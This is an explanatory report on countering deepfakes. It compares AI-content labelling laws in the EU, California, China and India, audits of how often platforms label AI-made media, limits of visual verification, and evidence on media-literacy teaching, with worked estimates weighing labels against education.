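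*Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards with 1,421 Americans on a mock social media site. Most participants first saw an infographic on reverse image search. Everyone then judged four posts. All four had genuine pictures, but two had misleading captions.

People who saw the infographic but got no reward rated the misleading posts about as accurate as the accurate ones, with a discernment score of −0.04 on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who earned money for each search scored 0.25, and also said they were more likely to search in future (4.34 out of 5, compared with 3.94). Knowing how to search was evidently not enough, and even people paid to search were far from reliable at telling the posts apart.

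Rewards for correct answers had no significant effect at first. A week later, when no rewards were offered, the people who had received them scored about a quarter of a point higher than those who had not. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a lasting improvement in judgement, but memory could also explain it. People had learned from the rewards right away which answers were correct, and four of the six posts in the second test were repeated from the first.

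People can't reasonably check every clip they see. The fact-checker in Wineburg and McGrew's study took 80 seconds, and at that pace someone who sees 150 clips a day would need three hours and 20 minutes to check them all. Checking only the ten they might share or act on would take about 13 minutes, though a beginner would be slower. It therefore matters a great deal which clips people choose to check, and they will usually miss a fake that seems unremarkable.

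### When the search results are poor

Lateral reading moves the viewer's trust from the clip to the search results, which can also mislead. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study of more than a hundred college students who mostly treated a higher Google ranking as a sign of reliability. Searching for the exact words of a false caption tends to find other people repeating it. Searching for neutral words, such as the name of the town and "dam", is more likely to find independent reports.

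Professional verifiers have better tools but face the same limits. *AI fakes make visual investigations harder to trust* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises interviews from the Columbia Journalism Review. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions, even without a deepfake to confuse them. The Associated Press later amended its visual investigation, CNN added an editor's note, and The New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage. A viewer who checked one of these outlets in the first days could have found an answer that the outlet later had to qualify.

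The material for such checks is also becoming scarcer. Alison Killing of the Financial Times said far less public footage had come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine, so investigators have fewer angles to compare. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. Google Earth later briefly offered a tool that could generate fake satellite views, but Google withdrew it after criticism.

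Some fakes are designed to seem genuine even after a viewer searches for the original. Henk van Ess, a verification expert, describes "hybrid AI" pictures that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The place, weather and date will be correct, and a reverse image search may lead to reports of the real event. The viewer would have to find the original picture and compare the badges. Van Ess thinks anyone who relies only on traditional detective work, or only on an automatic detector, will probably fail.

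Using both costs money. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software. The BBC has closed its social media investigations unit. People can find an independent check of a clip only if somebody has had the time and money to make one.

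## What laws, platforms and schools do in practice

By December 2026 the European Union, California, China and India all had laws on labelling AI-made media, but only a third of the deepfakes on politics, war and similar subjects in a recent audit were labelled. No comparable law requires anyone to teach adults how to check a video, and the available figures suggest that only a minority have been taught this.

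### Who has to label under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that supply AI tools and those who use them. Suppliers must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, sound and text their tools produce, and make it possible to detect that mark. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it was made with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that viewers must be able to see or hear this notice without special software, so the supplier's hidden mark isn't enough.

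The Act's definition of a deepfake covers not only fake footage of famous people but also realistic scenes of things that could plausibly exist, such as a flood in an ordinary street. Tools that only help with standard editing don't have to mark their output, and obvious satire or fiction needs only a discreet notice. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it, but this exemption doesn't apply to deepfake videos.

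The biggest gap in the labelling duty is the exemption for private individuals. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media don't have to label them. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and isn't exempt. Platforms that only distribute other people's videos have no labelling duty under the Act, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

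Suppose someone at home uses an AI tool to make a fake clip of a flooded street and posts it for fun. Under the AI Act, the company that supplied the tool must mark the file, but neither the person nor the platform has to label the post. Viewers will probably see a label only if the mark survives and the platform checks for it.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. The law lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. *Drowning in AI Slop* describes such marking as a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation.

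Open-source software leaves another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty applies to complete open-source AI systems but not to people who release only a component, such as a model. A forger with some technical skill could build a generator from such parts and leave out the mark.

### Dates and enforcement

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. As Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, an amendment gave suppliers of tools already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, and that grace period has now ended. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August. All the audits described below predate the December deadline, so they can't show what the full rules will achieve.

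Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the lower figure is the limit. National authorities do most of the enforcement. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the first fully established national enforcement body in the EU. It also reports that officials are still drafting common technical standards for marking.

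The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out how suppliers can mark content and how professional users can label it, and offers an optional EU icon. The Commission says 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its list of signatories does not include TikTok, Elon Musk's xAI, or the video-generator companies Runway and Luma. Companies that haven't signed must still follow the law and show in some other way that they comply.

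### California, China and India

The other three laws divide the duties differently.

| | Company supplying the tool | Platform | Person posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must add a machine-readable mark | No duty under the AI Act; very large platforms must reduce systemic risks | Must label deepfakes if acting professionally |
| California | Must add a hidden mark, offer a visible label and provide a free detection tool | From January 2027, must look for provenance data and show it to users | No general duty |
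| China | Must add visible labels and hidden marks | Must check for marks and label posts | Must declare AI-made content |
| India | Must add a prominent label and, where feasible, a permanent identifier | Large social platforms must ask users for a declaration, check it and label posts | Must answer the platform's question |

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound from generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. From 2027, these platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data from files if keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of recording provenance data.

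China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, set out three levels of certainty for platforms to use. If a platform finds a hidden mark in a post, it must tell viewers that the post is AI-made. If it finds no mark but the user declares AI use, it must tell them that the post may be AI-made. If it finds only other signs of AI use, it must label the post as "suspected". These labels are more informative than a yes-or-no label, although a "suspected" label on genuine footage could still make people doubt it. Users can ask an AI tool's supplier for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves.

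India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, amend its existing regulations for online services. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least a tenth of the image, but the government dropped that requirement from the final version.

China and India therefore ask tool suppliers, platforms and users to act, so a post might still get a label if one of them doesn't. In the EU, a private user's post depends much more on the hidden mark. But a broader law doesn't necessarily produce more labels. The audits below also tested platforms mainly from a European or American perspective.

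*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists South Korea and Vietnam among the other countries with labelling rules approved or about to take effect. The British government was considering a labelling requirement in March 2026, according to *AI labels* by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

### The platforms' own rules

Platforms' own rules often go further than the AI Act because they apply to private users. As of August 2026, YouTube and TikTok required people to disclose realistic AI-made or significantly altered content. Instagram required disclosure for realistic video and audio but not for still images. X offered a label but did not generally require people to use it, though it banned some kinds of deceptive synthetic media.

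All four platforms also label some posts automatically. They mostly look for marks left by their own AI tools or for industry signals such as C2PA records. In May 2026 YouTube added an internal detection system that doesn't depend only on such marks. X doesn't disclose its methods. On Instagram and TikTok, which show who applied a label, users had applied about 40% of the labels the researchers found.

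TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, but nobody can work out what share of AI-made videos that covers without knowing how many have been posted.

Some platforms now limit the reach of some AI-generated content. In August 2026 Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. LinkedIn has introduced software that reduces the reach of low-quality AI posts. Such rules may make feeds more pleasant, but they also give creators a reason to hide AI use, because admitting it could shrink their audience.

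### How much AI content gets a label

Researchers have measured how often platforms label AI-made media by uploading AI-made files themselves and by looking for AI-made posts already in circulation. Uploading gives a more certain answer because the researcher knows how each file was made. But these files usually come straight from the generator with their marks intact, while a deceptive clip may have lost its marks as it passed through several apps, or someone may have removed them on purpose.

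In the autumn of 2025 Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Mantzarlis repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

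*Drowning in AI Slop* used both methods. On 21 September 2026 the researchers uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels a day later. They also examined 400 posts found in late August by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes.

| Audit | Sample | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
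| Mantzarlis, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes already in circulation | 33% |

The results suggest improvement, but not a clear trend. Instagram went from the lowest labelling rate in March to the highest in September, when it labelled 14 of 17 uploads (82%). Meta may have improved its system, but the two tests also used different tools and upload methods. YouTube labelled five of eight files in September, so one different result would have changed its rate by more than 12 percentage points.

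The 33% figure for circulating deepfakes is the most relevant to viewers, but it is imprecise. It comes from only 43 posts, so the margin of error would range from about 20% to 48% even if the posts were a random sample, which they weren't. The researchers also counted only fakes they could recognise, so they may have missed the most convincing ones, whose labelling rate is unknown.

Labels were more common on deepfakes found through search words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". People who advertise their use of AI may be more willing to label it, or platforms may add labels in response to those words. Either way, the average labeling rate for all AI-made posts would overstate how often labels appear on posts whose makers hide their use of AI.

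In an earlier study in 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, found labels on about half of the AI-made posts in TikTok search results and 23% of those on Instagram. The Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts, three of which had labels.

### Where the chain breaks

An automatic label appears only if the tool that made the file marks it, the mark survives until upload, and the platform recognises it. Some fakes are missed at each step, so even fairly reliable steps can together produce poor coverage. In a hypothetical case where 80% of fakes had a mark, 80% of those marks survived and platforms recognised 80% of the survivors, only about 51% of fakes would get a label (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

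The September test gives a rough idea of how well platforms recognise marks. Fifteen of the 17 files contained signals that free checking tools could read, while the other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads with readable signals, or 65%.

Whether platforms recognised AI-generated uploads depended on which company had made the tool. They labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's files also had signed C2PA records and watermarks, and Instagram and X labelled them, but TikTok and YouTube didn't. X labelled nothing made with CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, YouTube had labelled all the OpenAI material in Mantzarlis's test in March, so a platform that labels a tool's output may not keep doing so.

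Some of these failures happen because a mark follows one published standard and the platform checks for a different one. IPTC reports that Meta AI recorded the origin of its images in a standard description field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't.

Posting a file often removes the signals that the next platform could use to identify it as AI-generated. When the researchers downloaded their September uploads, most of the original signals were gone, including most signed records. The exceptions were watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still detect. TikTok consistently attached new signals showing it had labelled a file, and YouTube did so for some files. Someone who downloads a labelled clip and posts it elsewhere may therefore remove the label without meaning to. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data should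 help from 2027, at least on platforms that apply it to all their users.

If platforms recognise 65% of readable marks on ordinary posts, as they did in the test, and posts get labels in no other way, a label rate of 33% would mean that about half of deepfakes arrive with a readable mark (0.33 ÷ 0.65). The real share is probably lower, because users apply some labels themselves. Better recognition by platforms could therefore raise coverage considerably, but many fakes would still have no readable mark.

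### Labels on genuine posts

The upload audits used only AI-made files, so they can't show how often platforms label real footage as AI. Among the circulating posts that researchers examined, five had a platform label even though the researchers had found no clear signs of AI. Those labels may have been wrong, or the platforms may have detected something the researchers missed.

People whose genuine work is mistakenly labeled as AI-generated often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that described an appeal process for such mistakes. YouTube's newer system lets creators remove labels based on its internal detection, but not those based on more reliable signals. This lets honest creators correct errors, but dishonest ones can also use it to remove correct labels.

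Mistakes will matter more as platforms turn to software that guesses from the content itself whether a post is AI-made. Platforms' real error rates aren't public, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that 5% of posts are AI-made, and that a detector catches 60% of them and wrongly labels 2% of the rest. In 1,000 posts, it would correctly label 30 and wrongly label 19, so nearly two in five labels would be wrong. A platform could report the 60% as a success without mentioning the 19 genuine posts it wrongly labeled.

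### What schools teach

European law is much less demanding about education. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires companies to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Companies don't have to teach their customers or the public, or guarantee any particular level of knowledge. National governments remain responsible for schools.

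Finland is the best-known example of a country that teaches media literacy throughout school. Its national core curriculum, which schools began using in 2016, includes "multiliteracy" among seven broad skills that teachers must develop across subjects. Pupils learn to interpret, produce and critically judge text, pictures, sound and video. A history class might compare accounts of a war, while an art class might study how a photograph influences its viewer. A government agency, the National Audiovisual Institute, also has a legal duty to promote media education.

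The curriculum spreads this teaching across subjects, so it sets no separate number of hours for it. Much therefore depends on the teacher, and it is hard to tell whether a Finnish pupil gets more or less practice in checking sources than the American students who had six lessons in lateral reading.

In England, pupils meet parts of media literacy in subjects such as computing, English and citizenship. Citizenship is compulsory in state secondary schools that follow the national curriculum, though the curriculum doesn't set teaching hours for it. It isn't compulsory in primary schools, but in November 2025, after an independent curriculum review, the government said it would make it compulsory there too and include media literacy in it. Schools are due to start teaching the revised curriculum in September 2028, after today's ten-year-olds have left primary school.

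The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its test of 15-year-olds in dozens of education systems. Students will work in a simulated online environment with tools such as a search engine, social media and an AI assistant. The test will measure how well they judge the credibility of information and how they use these tools to communicate and create. The results should be better evidence than counts of lessons, because they will show what students can do.

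PISA won't show which national programme caused a good result, because countries also differ in wealth, language and the quality of their news. It also won't test people who have already left school.

### How many adults have had any teaching

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has had a legal duty to promote media literacy since 2003, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 made that duty more specific. Ofcom carries out research, funds projects and encourages platforms to help their users. But it can't require adults to attend a course, and many people may see a campaign without learning much from it.

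In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only about a fifth of people across the countries covered said they had ever had any education or training, formal or informal, in how to use news. Younger people were much more likely to say so. The figure is only a rough measure of reach, because the question covers everything from a school project to a full course, and people may have forgotten lessons from decades ago. The share who have practised lateral reading or reverse image search is probably smaller.

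### Coverage compared

About a third of recognised deepfakes on risky subjects carry a label, and about a fifth of adults report some teaching about news. The two figures are not directly comparable. A label can help everyone who sees the post it is attached to. Teaching reaches only the person taught, but it can help them judge any post, including old footage with a false caption.

Suppose that labelled and unlabelled deepfakes get the same number of views, and that people with and without training see the same posts. Then 67% of deepfake views would be of unlabelled fakes, and 80% would be by people without training. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of views in which an untrained person sees an unlabelled deepfake, which is 54%.

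That estimate is optimistic about the other 46%, since it counts labels that viewers never notice and lessons they never use. It also assumes no priority in which posts get labels. If platforms labelled the most popular deepfakes first, a much larger share of views would have a label even if two-thirds of the fakes still had none. Schools alone would take many years to reach most adults, because each year's school-leavers are only a small fraction of the adult population.

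## The case for labelling and the case for education

Neither labels nor media literacy lessons yet reach most people who watch a deepfake, so governments, platforms and schools have to decide which to expand first. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the work. Labelling relies mainly on the companies that make AI tools and run platforms, certifying real footage relies on camera makers and publishers, and education relies on viewers. Some critics would rather put the effort into reliable journalism, or doubt that AI fakes are the main problem.

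### Labelling what is synthetic

The great advantage of labels is that they require almost no effort from viewers. Once a platform recognises a fake, it can mark it for everyone. If a million people each spent 80 seconds checking the same clip, that would take about 22,000 hours in total.

Research on fact-checkers' warnings supports the general case for labelling. MIT IDE (2024), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises experiments in which these warnings generally reduced belief in false headlines and willingness to share them. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who distrust fact-checkers. However, these warnings marked headlines as false, which is a stronger message than "made with AI".

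The main objection to labelling is that deceivers won't cooperate. In *Make Your Mark (On “Deepfakes”)*, Binder and Newbury draw on interviews with 17 experts, one of whom called watermarks and provenance records "rusty bullets", meaning that they fall far short of a silver bullet. Some of the experts thought an average person might struggle to remove a watermark but a motivated deceiver would manage it.

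Defenders of labels can reply that labels can be useful even if they don't stop the best forgers. Someone who makes a fake flood clip for fun probably won't bother to remove the watermark, and the clip can still frighten people once others repost it. But defenders who argue this concede that labels work worst on the most deliberate deceptions.

### Certifying what is authentic

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it gets better at imitating reality. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he argues that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He suggests that camera manufacturers could sign pictures cryptographically at capture.

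Marking real media gets the incentives right, because a news photographer wants to prove how a video was made and a forger wants to hide it. Some of the experts that Binder and Newbury interviewed preferred this approach for that reason.

Engadget replies that Mosseri is shifting the problem to others and gives few details of how the system would work at the necessary scale. The criticism is fair, because cameras that sign their images are of little use if platforms remove the provenance records on upload. Mosseri also advises creators to post raw, unflattering pictures to show that they are real, but that can work only until people start asking AI tools for such pictures.

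Adam Mosseri doesn't think marking media is enough. According to BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, he also wants platforms to show an account's location, creation date and other posts. This would spare viewers some of the work of checking a source. It would also use the platform's own records, which are harder to fake than an account's description of itself.

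Viewers still need some education to use badges. Binder and Newbury compare opening a provenance record to reading a file's metadata, which average viewers don't do. They want campaigns to teach people how to read badges and not to dismiss content that lacks them. The second lesson will get harder to teach as badges spread, because a missing badge will then mean more.

### Teaching people to judge for themselves

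Education doesn't depend on the deceiver's cooperation. A viewer who has learned to check sources can check an unlabelled deepfake, or an old clip with a new caption, which an AI label wouldn't cover. Education may also be easier to provide at scale. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus ‘Infodemic’ Among Social Media Users in Africa*, point out that warnings on individual posts require fact-checkers to keep up with each new falsehood, whereas a platform can show the same general tips to everyone.

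Huang and Hu (2025) argue for practical instruction in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*. They gave Americans a warning about deepfakes, tips on identifying them, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection. A week later, accuracy was still high across all the groups, although people in some groups had become less confident in their abilities.

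Lessons take time, though, and people must remember to use them. One of Binder and Newbury's interviewees said that most people make snap judgements about what they see and don't investigate further. Lessons can also make people doubt real footage, as several experiments on tips and warnings have found.

Defenders of education can answer that a lesson's effect on trust depends on its content. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium with messages about fake news, reliable news or both. All of them made people more resistant to misinformation without generally reducing trust in accurate news, and the mixed message was particularly effective. Unlike a list of warning signs alone, a lesson that also describes good reporting gives people a reason to accept a story.

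### Who should bear the burden

Critics of education also object that it makes individuals responsible for a problem companies created. A company can watermark millions of videos by changing its software, while each viewer has to learn to spot the fakes and keep doing it. If a platform offers lessons instead of fixing its labels, anyone who is fooled may seem to be at fault for not paying attention.

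Leaving everything to institutions also has risks. *Countering Misinformation* distinguishes responses aimed at individuals from system-level responses, such as laws against spreading misinformation. It describes the system-level responses as perhaps the most controversial because they could have adverse consequences. A government can use such laws to punish its critics. This objection is much weaker for AI labels, which leave the video up and indicate only how it was made. But a platform still does harm if it wrongly labels genuine footage of police violence as AI-generated.

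Neither labelling nor education can fully replace the other. In a private messaging group, no moderator sees a clip before the members do, and an AI label doesn't show whether a real clip's caption is accurate. No lesson will enable viewers to detect a hidden watermark by eye. Binder and Newbury use an interviewee's phrase, "pipeline responsibility", for dividing the work among everyone from the people who train AI models to the people who watch the results. The phrase is useful as long as each company in the pipeline doesn't use it to justify leaving the work to the next.

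### Experiments with both measures

Few experiments test both labels and media literacy, and many compare only measures of one kind. For example, *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation*, by Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, tested AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes, all of which appear with the post.

The fullest test of both measures, alone and together, used a written article. Hameleers (2022), in *Separating truth from lies*, showed 1,091 people in the United States and the Netherlands a false story that blamed immigrants for rising violent crime, when crime was falling. Some participants first read a literacy message advising them to check the source, look for the facts and ask whether the argument made sense. Some saw a fact-check after the article, which either correctly rated the story false or wrongly rated it true. The table shows changes on seven-point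 scales, compared with people who saw neither measure.

| Measure | Perceived accuracy of the article | Agreement with its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy message | −0.25 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Correct fact-check | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| Both | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| Wrong fact-check | +0.33 | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Literacy message and wrong fact-check | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |

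Hameleers concludes that combining a fact-check with a media literacy message works best, but the evidence for this is weak. Adding the literacy message to a correct fact-check lowered perceived accuracy by only another 0.01 points. It lowered agreement by another 0.09, less than the standard error of either estimate (0.11). If the separate effects of the fact-check and the message had added up, perceived accuracy would have fallen by 0.70 instead of 0.46.

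On its own, the wrong fact-check made the false story seem 0.33 points more accurate. Among people who had read the literacy message, it made the story seem 0.26 points more accurate (from −0.25 to +0.01), so the message gave little protection against the wrong verdict, although the two effects roughly cancelled out. All the articles were false, so the experiment can't show whether the literacy message also lowered belief in true stories.

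Two earlier studies that Hameleers discusses give less support for combining the measures. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning with advice on recognising false information had weaker effects than flags on false items, lowered belief in true information too, and didn't make the flags more effective. Vraga and colleagues found that a literacy message didn't strengthen an expert's correction. In the experiments with deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, only the fact-check substantially reduced belief.

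Labels and reminders to consider accuracy may work better together than alone. In *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, Chan, Yi and colleagues showed people in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong five true and five false posts, some labelled "True" or "False". Neither the labels nor a reminder to consider accuracy had a direct effect, but the reminder and the "False" label together reduced both belief in false news and willingness to share it. Perhaps the reminder made people notice the label more. This is only indirect evidence about education, because people don't learn a skill from a reminder.

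The best result favouring education over labels comes from Offer-Westort and colleagues, who recruited Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria to chat with an automated account that showed them posts about COVID-19. They first tried 40 combinations of measures on 4,553 people, assigning more people to the combinations that seemed to work. They then tested the most promising measures separately on 10,683 others.

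Fact-check flags had no effect on what people intended to share. Facebook's tips for spotting misinformation reduced intended sharing of false posts by 7.5%, and a reminder about accuracy reduced it by 4.5%. Without any intervention, people intended to share about 44% of the false posts, so the tips prevented about three intended shares per 100 false posts. The result for flags conflicts with the experiments MIT IDE describes, possibly because the countries and subject matter differed. The flag result also concerns sharing, which may change even when belief doesn't.

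None of these experiments pairs an AI label on a video with a lesson on judging video, so for now comparing the two means combining results from separate studies.

### A worked comparison

Suppose 100 people each watch the same 100 fake videos, which makes 10,000 viewings. Labels cover a share k of the videos and cut belief in them by r percentage points. Teaching reaches a share m of the viewers and cuts their belief by e points. Labels prevent more false beliefs if:

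k × r > m × e

The audit of circulating deepfakes gives k = 33%. If half of viewers would otherwise believe the post, the weakest result for a plain AI label in the earlier American experiments gives r = 6. About a fifth of adults report some teaching about news, so m = 20%. The estimate of e comes from the illustrated tips that Geissler and colleagues tested, which raised detection of fakes by 13 points straight after the lesson and about 5 points two weeks later.

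| | Labels | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | 33% × 6 = 2.0 points | 20% × 13 = 2.6 points |
| Two weeks later | 33% × 6 = 2.0 points | 20% × 5 = 1.0 point |

In the first case, teaching prevents 260 of the 10,000 viewings from ending in a false belief, and labels prevent 198. In the second, teaching prevents 100, so labels prevent more.

These inputs are rough. The coverage figure comes from only 43 deepfakes. r comes from a measured effect but depends on an assumption about how many people believe unlabelled posts. The 20% is also measured, but it covers any teaching about news, and treating all of it as equal to fresh illustrated tips is generous. The 5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Both effects come from still pictures, but r is a change in belief in a claim, while e is a change in recognising that AI made a picture.

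Counting mistakes about true videos can reverse the ranking in the first case. In the main study by Geissler and colleagues, the illustrated tips made people reject an estimated four more of every 100 real pictures. For labels, suppose that platforms wrongly label 2% of true videos and that each wrong label also cuts belief by 6 points (both invented figures). With 100 true videos alongside the 100 fakes, teaching causes 80 wrongful rejections (20 viewers × 100 videos × 4%) and labels cause 12 (2 videos × 100 viewers × 6%). The next table subtracts these mistakes from the false beliefs prevented.

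| True videos for every 100 fakes | Share of fakes | Net benefit of labels | Net benefit of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 198 | 260 |
| 100 | 50% | 186 | 180 |
| 400 | 20% | 150 | −60 |
| 1,900 | 5% | −30 | −1,260 |

Teaching no longer does better than labels once about half the videos are true. When only 5% are fake, both labels and teaching cause more mistakes than they prevent, but teaching causes far more. At that rate, teaching is better than labels only if believing a fake does at least about 21 times as much harm as rejecting a true video.

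This result depends heavily on the four extra rejections. A lesson that left belief in true videos unchanged would prevent 260 false beliefs in every row, so it would always beat labels. The study by Geissler and colleagues was too small to show whether the illustrated tips leave that belief unchanged.

The comparison also leaves out two effects that could matter. Labels may make people more likely to believe unlabelled videos, both true and fake, which would help or hurt depending on the proportion of each. The comparison also counts only AI fakes, so it excludes any help that teaching gives people in judging genuine footage with a false caption.

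Offer-Westort and colleagues found that counting true posts as well as false ones can change how interventions rank. Their overall score subtracted one point for each false post a person intended to share and added half a point for each true one. The Facebook tips reduced false sharing more than the accuracy reminder did, but the reminder scored higher overall.

### Combining the measures

Many researchers avoid choosing between labelling and education by recommending a combination of measures. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) finds that no single countermeasure is enough against a capable attacker, and favours a layered defence of provenance records, watermarks, automated detection and human oversight. ScienceUpFirst's *Tackling misinformation requires combatting it from all angles* (2022) describes a study that similarly concluded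 that a combined approach could substantially reduce the amount of misinformation online. Because that study concerned how common misinformation is, it doesn't show that people would get better at judging what remains.

The worked comparison supports combining labels and lessons even if they don't strengthen each other, because most of the benefit arises where each reaches viewings the other misses. Only 660 of the 10,000 viewings would involve both a trained viewer and a labelled fake. If the label added nothing in those cases, the two measures together would still prevent about 418 false beliefs, compared with 458 if their effects added up.

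Labels and media education don't always fail independently. A skilled deceiver can remove the marks that labels rely on, choose the generator that leaves the fewest flaws and build the clip around a real photograph of the right place. The fake most likely to escape labelling is then also the one most likely to fool a trained viewer. Combining the two measures should therefore help more against careless fakes than against a well-planned one released shortly before an election.

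It also costs more, and a government with a fixed budget has to decide what to pay for first. *Combating misinformation*, a study of 33,233 Americans, tested nine measures in the same setting and found that a wide variety could help people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones. If several measures work, it may be better to choose between them by cost and reach than by which psychological theory is right.

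### Strengthening reliable outlets first

All these measures depend on someone establishing the facts. A badge is little help if the signer is careless, and lateral reading fails when no reliable outlet has reported the event. Binder and Newbury's interviewees repeatedly stressed building up trusted sources alongside education. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment by Campante and colleagues offers some support for this, since after learning how hard AI images are to spot, readers more often visited a newspaper they trusted.

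If most videos are true, helping viewers trust true videos can also correct more mistakes than helping them reject fakes. Take a viewer who sees 1,900 true videos and 100 fakes, and believes half the fakes. Persuading that viewer to accept three more in every 100 true videos would correct 57 mistakes, while eliminating belief in fakes would correct only 50. This comparison counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a single convincing fraud could do more damage than many wrongly doubted news reports.

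However, good journalism is expensive, and it doesn't help people who never see it or who distrust its producers. The lightest readers in the German experiment showed no detectable increase in visits. Raising trust is also the wrong aim if an outlet hasn't earned it, so the money would have to go into verification and corrections rather than advertising.

### Whether AI fakes are the wrong target

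Sceptics doubt that AI fakes deserve this much attention. *Don't Panic Yet* makes this argument about elections, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that alarming articles about disinformation had political side effects. Sceptics can also point out that more than three quarters of what Full Fact checks is not AI-generated false content. On this view, even perfect AI labels would not address most deception, and a campaign about deepfakes could make people distrust real news.

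Full Fact and the University of Westminster's study of 112 AI fakes is the other side's best evidence. People in Britain saw these fakes tens of millions of times. The researchers identified possible consequences in eight areas, including vigilante violence, financial fraud and harm to health, and 39 of the possible outcomes could have affected a large part or all of society. But these are judgements about what could happen, and the researchers saw little or no potential for such consequences in most of the fakes.

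The sceptics' argument is a stronger objection to general alarm and AI labels than to teaching people to check sources. Looking up where a clip came from can expose both deepfakes and misused genuine recordings, so that skill would be worth teaching even if the sceptics are right about AI. Their argument is weakest for frauds aimed at particular people. A fake video of a relative asking for money can ruin someone even if deepfakes never change an election, and the best defence is to call the relative back on a known number.
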